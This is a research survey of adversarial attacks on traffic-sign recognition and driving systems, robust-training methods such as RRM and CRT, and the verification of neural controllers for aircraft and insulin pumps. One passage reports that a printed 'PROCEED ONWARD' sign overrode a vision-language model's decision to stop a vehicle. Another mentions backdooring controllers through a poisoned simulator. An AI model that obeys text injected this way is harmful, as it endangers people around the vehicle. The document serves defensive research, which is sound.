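The Science Museum asked to include the sign in the exhibition "Driverless: Who is in Control?", according to UW Security and Privacy Lab's *See our work on Adversarial Machine Learning at the Science Museum* (2019). The exhibition was due to run until October 2020. In the Science Museum Group's online collection catalogue, *US Stop Sign with adversarial examples* lists the sign as object L2019-494, 762 millimetres across, and credits the universities of Washington, Michigan and California, Berkeley, along with Stony Brook. A second entry, *Adversarial Stickers*, covers eight printed stickers "made by Earlence Fernandes and colleagues". It's unclear whether the museum owns these objects or has them on loan.

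The catalogue describes the alterations as designed to confuse the computer in an autonomous vehicle. The team had never tested them on such a vehicle, and its 2018 detector paper left open how they would affect a complete driving system.

Others took up that question. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, but its method extended another group's work rather than RP2. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested RP2 most directly in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a study for the 2025 NDSS security conference. They borrowed or rented four recent cars from leading brands and drove them past altered signs at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park. Two cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, with one doing both, so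 the team had five functions to attack.

Carmakers keep their models secret, so Wang and colleagues computed each attack on YOLO v5 and on Faster R-CNN and hoped it would also work on the cars' models. They tried three published attacks in 30 combinations, running each combination three times. In 28 of the 30, the attack failed every time. RP2 succeeded in one of its ten combinations, hiding the stop sign from one car in all three runs, but it couldn't hide a speed limit sign from the same car.

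The original code was not public, so the tests used a reconstruction of RP2. It seems a fair one, with a success rate of 60.5% in a setup where the original had 63.5%. But with only three runs per test, an attack that works a third of the time would still fail all three in about 30% of tests, so some of the attacks that failed may have a weak effect.

Wang and colleagues also discovered that the cars did not behave as the stop-sign team had assumed. In three of the four, a sign shown for one second stayed in memory for at least a minute, until the car had driven past the spot. One clear view can therefore defeat an attack that hides the sign in most frames. Suppose the approach consists of *m* stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and that an attack succeeds in stretch *j* with probability *f*. The chances of hiding a real sign for the whole approach, and of making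 the car see a false one, are then

$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{j=1}^{m}f_j,\qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j)$$

With five stretches and a 50% success rate in each, the attacker has a 3% chance of hiding a sign and a 97% chance of making one appear.

Wang and colleagues measured RP2's success in each distance range on YOLO v2, the model the detector attack was designed for. RP2 hid the stop sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Its average success rate was 56.8%, but taking memory into account lowered the estimate to 6.6%.

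The 6.6% figure was calculated, not measured in cars. It treats the stretches as independent, so it may be too low if the same light or camera angle helps the attack in every stretch. Memory can't explain all the failures, because RP2 worked on a car that memorises stop signs and failed on the one that doesn't. Differences between the carmakers' models and the two public ones probably matter as well.

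A later test supports the formula's other prediction, that false signs are easier. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or street art but that cars detect as signs. The attack succeeded 97% of the time on two commercial cars, with ten passes in each scenario. The cars displayed a speed limit of 5 kilometres per hour or a warning about children crossing. This is strong evidence that physical attacks can work on commercial cars, though it is of little use for judging RP2, which mostly hides or changes existing signs.

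RP2 still works on newer classifiers. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) stuck two printed bars on a real speed-limit sign and photographed it from four distances, up to about 4.6 metres. Four classifiers with ordinary training identified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases. A training method that uses written descriptions of signs raised this to 12. The test used only one sign and, again, classifiers rather than complete driving systems.

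### Driving systems that read

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which take in images and text and respond in words. Such a model can describe a scene and choose an action, so an attacker has to change how it interprets the whole situation, not just one label. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) argues that earlier physical attacks are hard to transfer to these systems because they target low-level perception. MohajerAnsari and colleagues likewise report that vision-language models are strongly robust to unseen attacks, which is why the team used such models to train smaller ones.

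That does not make the new systems safe, because attackers can design attacks for them. The camouflage study reports a pattern that causes wrong driving commands in several models and from many viewpoints. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) studies printed patches in the driving simulator CARLA, and *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) studies them across different model designs. Both papers treat the robustness of these systems as unsettled. It is also unclear how well the 2018 stickers would work against these systems.

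Vision-language models can read, which gives them a weakness that LISA-CNN never had. In *CHAI* (2025), one of these models controlled a small robotic vehicle and chose to stop when another vehicle blocked its path. The researchers then put up a printed sign reading "PROCEED ONWARD". Signs like this reliably changed the model's decisions, even though its written reasoning mentioned the risk of a collision.

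## Training experiments, simulation and proof at Stony Brook

After the stop-sign papers, Rahmati's machine-learning research shifted from attacking models to defending them. His publication list at Stony Brook University includes a 2020 workshop paper on whether attention masks improve robustness, several 2022 papers on robust training and, from 2023, papers on neural networks that control machines. It also lists some 2025 work with language models, such as Obfusc8, a tool that disguises scripts.

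Pratik Vaishnavi of Stony Brook is first author of the three main training studies, with Eykholt second and Rahmati last on each. A different team did the control research. Veena Krish, also of Stony Brook, co-wrote its four main studies and is first author of two. Bak, the formal-verification researcher who led the Air Force grants, co-wrote two of the four.

The two main training papers from 2022 list two Office of Naval Research grants as funding, so some of the Navy's energy-resilience money probably paid for research on image classifiers.

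### Why robust training is slow

One of the few defences that has held up against adversarial examples is to train the classifier on them. In ordinary training, a program shows the network an image, measures the error in its answer and adjusts the network's weights to reduce that error. Adversarial training adds a step. Before each adjustment, the program searches for the small change to the image that would increase the error most, then trains the network on the changed image. It looks for the weights θ that solve

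$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

where *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, *F* the classifier, δ the change, ε the largest change allowed and 𝓛 the error. These changes are faint noise across a digital image, a different threat from stickers on a sign.

The inner search takes most of the time. A common version has seven steps, each requiring a full forward and backward pass through the network, and the weight adjustment requires one more. In *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching*, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022) measured an average slowdown of about seven times. A developer who changes the network's design has to repeat this slow training. They designed their method, Robust Representation Matching (RRM), to avoid this.

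### Copying a robust teacher

RRM relies on Ilyas and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples, in which a classifier depends partly on statistical patterns that predict the label well but that a little noise can reverse. Adversarial training pushes the network towards features that are harder to reverse. If that is right, a second network could copy those features from the first without being trained on any adversarial examples.

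The developer first trains a teacher network adversarially and freezes it. The program then shows each ordinary image to both the teacher and a new student network. It compares their outputs at the second-to-last layer, where each network has turned the image into a list of numbers but has not yet chosen a label. The student's training minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(S(x),y\big)+\mathcal{L}_R\big(g_S(x),\,g_T(x)\big)$$

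The first term penalises wrong labels, and the second penalises differences between the student's list, *g_S*, and the teacher's, *g_T*. The weight λ balances the two terms and was only 0.005 in the main experiment. If the lists have different lengths, the developer adds a layer to one network. The only other extra computation is one forward pass through the teacher for each image.

The team first tested RRM on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The student was ResNet50, a large network, and the teachers were the smaller VGG11 and ResNet18. The test used AutoPGD, an automated white-box attack that could change each colour value by about 3% of its range.

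| Training method for ResNet50 | Training time | Time with teacher | Correct, ordinary images | Correct, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 1,808 min | – | 85.5% | 48.4% |
| Fast adversarial training | 193 min | – | 83.7% | 50.5% |
| Free adversarial training | 58 min | – | 77.7% | 45.2% |
| RRM, VGG11 teacher | 30 min | 58 min | 76.2% | 49.3% |
| RRM, ResNet18 teacher | 32 min | 92 min | 80.3% | 48.7% |

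"Fast" training here is the standard method with lower-precision arithmetic and a better schedule for the size of the weight adjustments. "Free" training also uses one backward pass for both the attack and the weight adjustment. RRM used the same arithmetic and scheduling improvements, which partly explain its 58-fold average speedup over standard training. RRM was about six times quicker than fast training, which had the best accuracy under attack, or two to three times quicker if the teacher's training time is included.

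The paper's main comparison is with free training, and RRM was about 1.8 times as fast. That figure also leaves out the time spent training the teacher. When that time is included, the VGG11 version only matches free training's speed and the ResNet18 version is slower, though both are more robust. Vaishnavi and colleagues argue that one teacher can serve any number of students, which is reasonable for a company that often updates its models but doesn't help someone who needs only one robust model.

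The results were weaker on Restricted-ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad classes. RRM cut ResNet50's training time from 254 hours to 14, or 47 including the teacher's training, but accuracy under attack fell from 84.4% to 67.9%. Accuracy under attack also fell for VGG16, another large network, from 80.9% to 73.3%.

The teacher in that experiment was AlexNet, an older and simpler network, and it scored 75.2% under attack, better than either student. On ordinary images it scored 87.7%, within about half a point of both students. A developer who could use any of the three would do better with the teacher. On CIFAR-10, the student trained from VGG11 was more robust than its teacher, but the ResNet18 teacher scored slightly higher than its student on both measures. So RRM is mainly useful when a developer needs the student's design for some other reason.

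Simple students also learned poorly from complex teachers. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, a VGG11 student with a ResNet50 teacher classified only 23.7% of attacked images correctly, compared with 46.1% for an adversarially trained VGG11. The team suspects that a small network can't reproduce all of a large one's robust features.

RRM clearly beat an earlier way of copying robustness, in which the student imitates the teacher's final probabilities. Students trained that way classified between 3% and 21% of attacked images correctly, compared with 46% to 47% for RRM. They had seemed more robust at first because the earlier method scales the network's outputs by a "temperature", and at the usual test setting the attack had almost no gradient to follow. When the team attacked at the temperature used in training, most of the apparent robustness disappeared.

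### Certificates and what they cover

Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on a model's robustness, because a better attack can lower it. A certificate avoids this problem by proving that no attack can alter the model's answer for a given image with a change within a stated size.

Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, applied the teacher idea to certificates from a technique called randomised smoothing. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and takes the label that the classifier gives most often. If that label wins easily, a small change to the original image can't make another label win. The size of change that the certificate covers is

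$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right]$$

where σ is the strength of the noise, *p*₁ the probability of the correct label, *p*₂ that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, and probabilities of 90% and 10%, *R* is about 0.32. The software has to estimate these probabilities from samples, so the certificate holds with high probability, for example 99%, and not with complete certainty.

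*R* is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value. If those values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white is a change of about 1.73. The main experiment's certificates had an average radius of roughly 0.55, so they cover faint noise across the image but not stickers like those on the stop sign.

The team called its method Certified Robustness Transfer, or CRT. The student sees noisy images and learns to match the teacher's output probabilities on the same images. The method doesn't compare internal layers. The training loss for one noisy image is

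$$\lVert z_T(x+\eta)-z_S(x+\eta)\rVert_2$$

where η is the noise and *z_T* and *z_S* are the two sets of probabilities. The teacher came from SmoothMix, a leading certified-training method that takes about five times as long as ordinary training.

On CIFAR-10, CRT's advantage over SmoothMix was much clearer in speed than in robustness. CRT used one teacher to train three newer network designs. Training all three took 11.7 hours, compared with 96.2 for SmoothMix, and CRT was still about three times as fast with the teacher's 19 hours included. The students' average certified radii were between 0.554 and 0.564, compared with 0.516 to 0.551 for SmoothMix, but some of that gap came from different training settings. When the team gave SmoothMix the same settings as CRT, its radii rose to between 0.528 and 0.559, and it did slightly better than CRT on one of the three designs.

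A low-compute alternative, which just adds noise to the training images, took about as long as CRT but gave radii of only 0.474 to 0.521 on the same designs. So the teacher increases the radius beyond what noise alone achieves.

On the larger ImageNet collection, CRT again produced students about as robust as their teacher. A ResNet50 student reached an average radius of 0.661, close to its smaller teacher's 0.653 but about a sixth below the 0.799 that SmoothMix achieved by training ResNet50 directly. The team says CRT remains effective on ImageNet, which is true if the aim is to match the teacher, but a developer who wanted the most robust ResNet50 would do better with SmoothMix.

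### Robustness on a new task

In both 2022 studies, teacher and student learn the same task. Many developers instead use transfer learning, in which they train a network on a large dataset and then adapt, or fine-tune, it for a new task with less data. *A Study of the Effects of Transfer Learning on Adversarial Robustness* (Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati, 2024) measured accuracy under attack and certified robustness across 12 new tasks. Transfer learning could help because it raised accuracy on ordinary images, which left more correct answers that could hold up under attack. Robustness did not carry over directly from the old task to the new one.

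Other researchers had reached different conclusions. An earlier paper, *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, reports that suitable fine-tuning preserves the original network's robustness. Hua (2024), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, found that a network can inherit robustness through linear probing, which trains a new final layer and leaves the rest unchanged. These findings may be compatible, because probing keeps the original features while full fine-tuning can overwrite them. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* gives some theoretical support for Hua's result by proving that the robustness of the features can constrain that of a linear predictor built on them.

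Adversarial training was still slow in 2025. Zhao and Bagchi (2025) write in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* that high robustness still requires adversarial training during fine-tuning, which can take up to ten times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Most downloadable pretrained models are not robust, and in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) studied how to get better results when fine-tuning them. Both papers are about adapting a model to a new task, so their results aren't directly comparable with RRM's or CRT's.

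The idea of a robust teacher remains in use, for example in the 2026 traffic-sign study by MohajerAnsari and colleagues.

### Breaking a controller

A controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes what its sensors read next. One wrong reading might do no harm, because the controller can correct course a moment later, or it might start a series of errors that ends in a crash.

Researchers test such systems in two ways. Falsification is a search for inputs that break a safety rule, such as one that aircraft must stay at least 500 feet apart. Failing to find such inputs does not prove that none exist. Verification is an attempt to prove that none exist within stated limits. Falsification can be as simple as running a simulator many times, but each run takes time. In a paper that SUNY lists as *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights*, Bak, Rahmati and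 colleagues have worked on speeding up the search with a surrogate, a simpler mathematical model that stands in for the full system.

In *Zero-One Attack*, Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024) attacked a controller for Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot. The attacker adds small errors to the robot's sensor readings to try to lower the reward that the controller was trained to earn by running well. An outer search compares the results of different options without needing to know how the simulator works. An inner search uses the network's gradients to find the sensor errors, which leaves the slower outer search with fewer quantities to adjust.

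The attack got past the strongest defence then available and degraded performance 195% more than the best earlier attack. In a second version, the attacker could also shift when the controller ran. This is a plausible weakness because real-time software usually guarantees that a task will run once in each period, but not exactly when. With both kinds of interference, the figure rose to 522%. These percentages compare attacks and are not failure rates, but they show that a controller can look robust mainly because earlier attacks were weak, as happened with the image classifiers that copied a teacher's probabilities.

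The attacker in Half Cheetah could interfere throughout a run. *Understanding Minimal-Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Krish and Rahmati, 2025) limited the attacker to a few consecutive moments. Previous work had tried to choose the most damaging moments wherever they fell, which requires an attacker who can start and stop interfering at any time. Krish and Rahmati's attack, SequΛ, drastically reduced the performance of simulated robots by interfering during one brief window. It worked as well as attacks spread over separate moments, so an attacker with only brief access may still be dangerous.

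### Proving how much noise is safe

A failed attack doesn't prove that a better one would also fail. In *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*, Krish, Mata and colleagues (2024) worked out the smallest amount of sensor noise that can cause a failure from a given starting state. Any smaller amount is provably safe, within the limits of the search.

If *x* is the system's true state, δ the error in the sensor readings, *a* the action that the network chooses and *h* the simulator, each step of a run is

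$$x_{i+1}=h\big(x_i,\;a(x_i+\delta_i)\big)$$

The noise level of a run is its largest single error, measured relative to the possible range of that reading. The program builds a tree of possible runs. At each state, it uses a verification tool to find how much noise would make the network choose each of the other actions. It then follows the branch that needs the least noise and repeats this until a run breaks the safety rule. The search would have found any failure that needs less noise earlier, so the first failure it finds is the one that needs the least.

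The team applied the method to four simulated systems. ACAS Xu is a proposed neural-network version of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and Dubins Rejoin guides an aircraft flying in formation. Cart Pole and Lunar Lander are standard exercises in reinforcement learning.

| System | Failure | Least noise found |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | aircraft within 500 feet of each other | 0.6% |
| Dubins Rejoin | aircraft within 150 feet of the leader | 7.2% |
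| Cart Pole | pole tips past 12 degrees or cart runs off its track | 1.6% |
| Lunar Lander | craft lands off target or drifts too far sideways | 0.1% |

The paper's abstract describes the unsafe deviations as under 1% of the sensor range, but this is true of only two of the four systems. For ACAS Xu, 0.6% means an error of up to 385 feet in the distance to the other aircraft, along with small errors in the angles. An error of about 5 degrees in the bearing alone was also enough to make the system unsafe. Lunar Lander's very low figure may partly reflect a poor controller, since many of its runs crashed without any noise. The team excluded those starting states.

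Persistent errors were much more dangerous than isolated ones. Most failures of the two aircraft systems needed noise in over 75% of steps, and no failure of any of the four systems came from a single bad reading.

Researchers can also judge other attacks against the exact minimum. On Cart Pole, where the minimum was 1.6%, the best of three published attacks first succeeded at 1.65% and the other two at more than 13%. Testing the controller with either weaker attack alone would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

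The guarantee covers only one starting state at a time (or, for ACAS Xu, one final collision), which is narrower than the title suggests. The figures for whole systems come from sampling many such states or collisions. In the ACAS Xu experiment, a guided search got close to the minimum in about 110 samples, while random sampling needed over 200, but the guided search didn't always find the lowest value. The method also looks only a limited number of steps ahead. The Cart Pole proof covers 15 steps, which is less than a third of a second in the standard version of that exercise.

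Earlier researchers had also verified neural controllers in a loop. *Neural Network Control Policy Verification With Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* describes a condition that guarantees safety when noise stays below a chosen limit, but a system that doesn't meet the condition may still be safe. Krish and colleagues contributed a way to find the exact threshold and the run that reaches it.

### Controllers for insulin

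Rahmati's group then studied bad sensor readings in a medical device. *Securing Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) describes an artificial pancreas as a connected glucose sensor, insulin pump and algorithm that sets the dose. Unlike the threat in WattsUpDoc, the danger here doesn't require malware, since the device can harm a patient if its software relies on a faulty sensor.

In *Security Analysis of RL-Based Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Chang, Krish and Rahmati (2024) tested RL4BG, a prominent controller that learned its dosing by reinforcement learning. They simulated denial of service, which represented the worst case for a failing sensor, and a longer-lasting manipulation of the sensor that was harder to notice. Either could come from an attacker or an ordinary fault.

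The 2024 paper concluded that such controllers "may be vulnerable" to abnormal readings. The book chapter *On the Security of RL–Based Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2026), by Chang, Krish and Rahmati, states the vulnerability as fact. The chapter is an updated summary of the same study, so its firmer wording does not reflect a second, independent finding. Both versions call for training that makes these controllers robust, which connects this work to the group's earlier research on classifiers.

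### From test to deployed system

A CIFAR-10 score is good evidence about which of two training methods works better against a particular attack. It doesn't measure the failure rate of a camera on a car, because real attackers aren't limited to faint noise and real images differ from the test set.

A proof is stronger, but it applies only to the system in the proof. Krish and colleagues had reduced Dubins Rejoin from continuous steering to 16 combinations of rudder and throttle so that the search could handle it. When they replayed the harmful noise on the original version, the aircraft came closer together but never collided. The original controller may well have a weakness that the simplified model lacks.

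Simulators let researchers repeat aircraft crashes or drug dosing errors thousands of times without hurting anyone, but the results depend on how faithful the simulator is and can also depend on who built it. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes how a malicious developer could subtly alter a training simulator to plant a backdoor in a controller. The controller then performs well until it meets a particular trigger, so ordinary tests could easily miss the problem.

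*GlucOS* (2024), from another project, describes an insulin-delivery system whose developers proved that its critical components were correct, tested it in simulation and then deployed it with seven people. They report that it kept users safe and improved glucose control even under attack. Seven people are too few to reveal rare failures, but the trial did test the system on people, which the Stony Brook study of RL4BG did not do.
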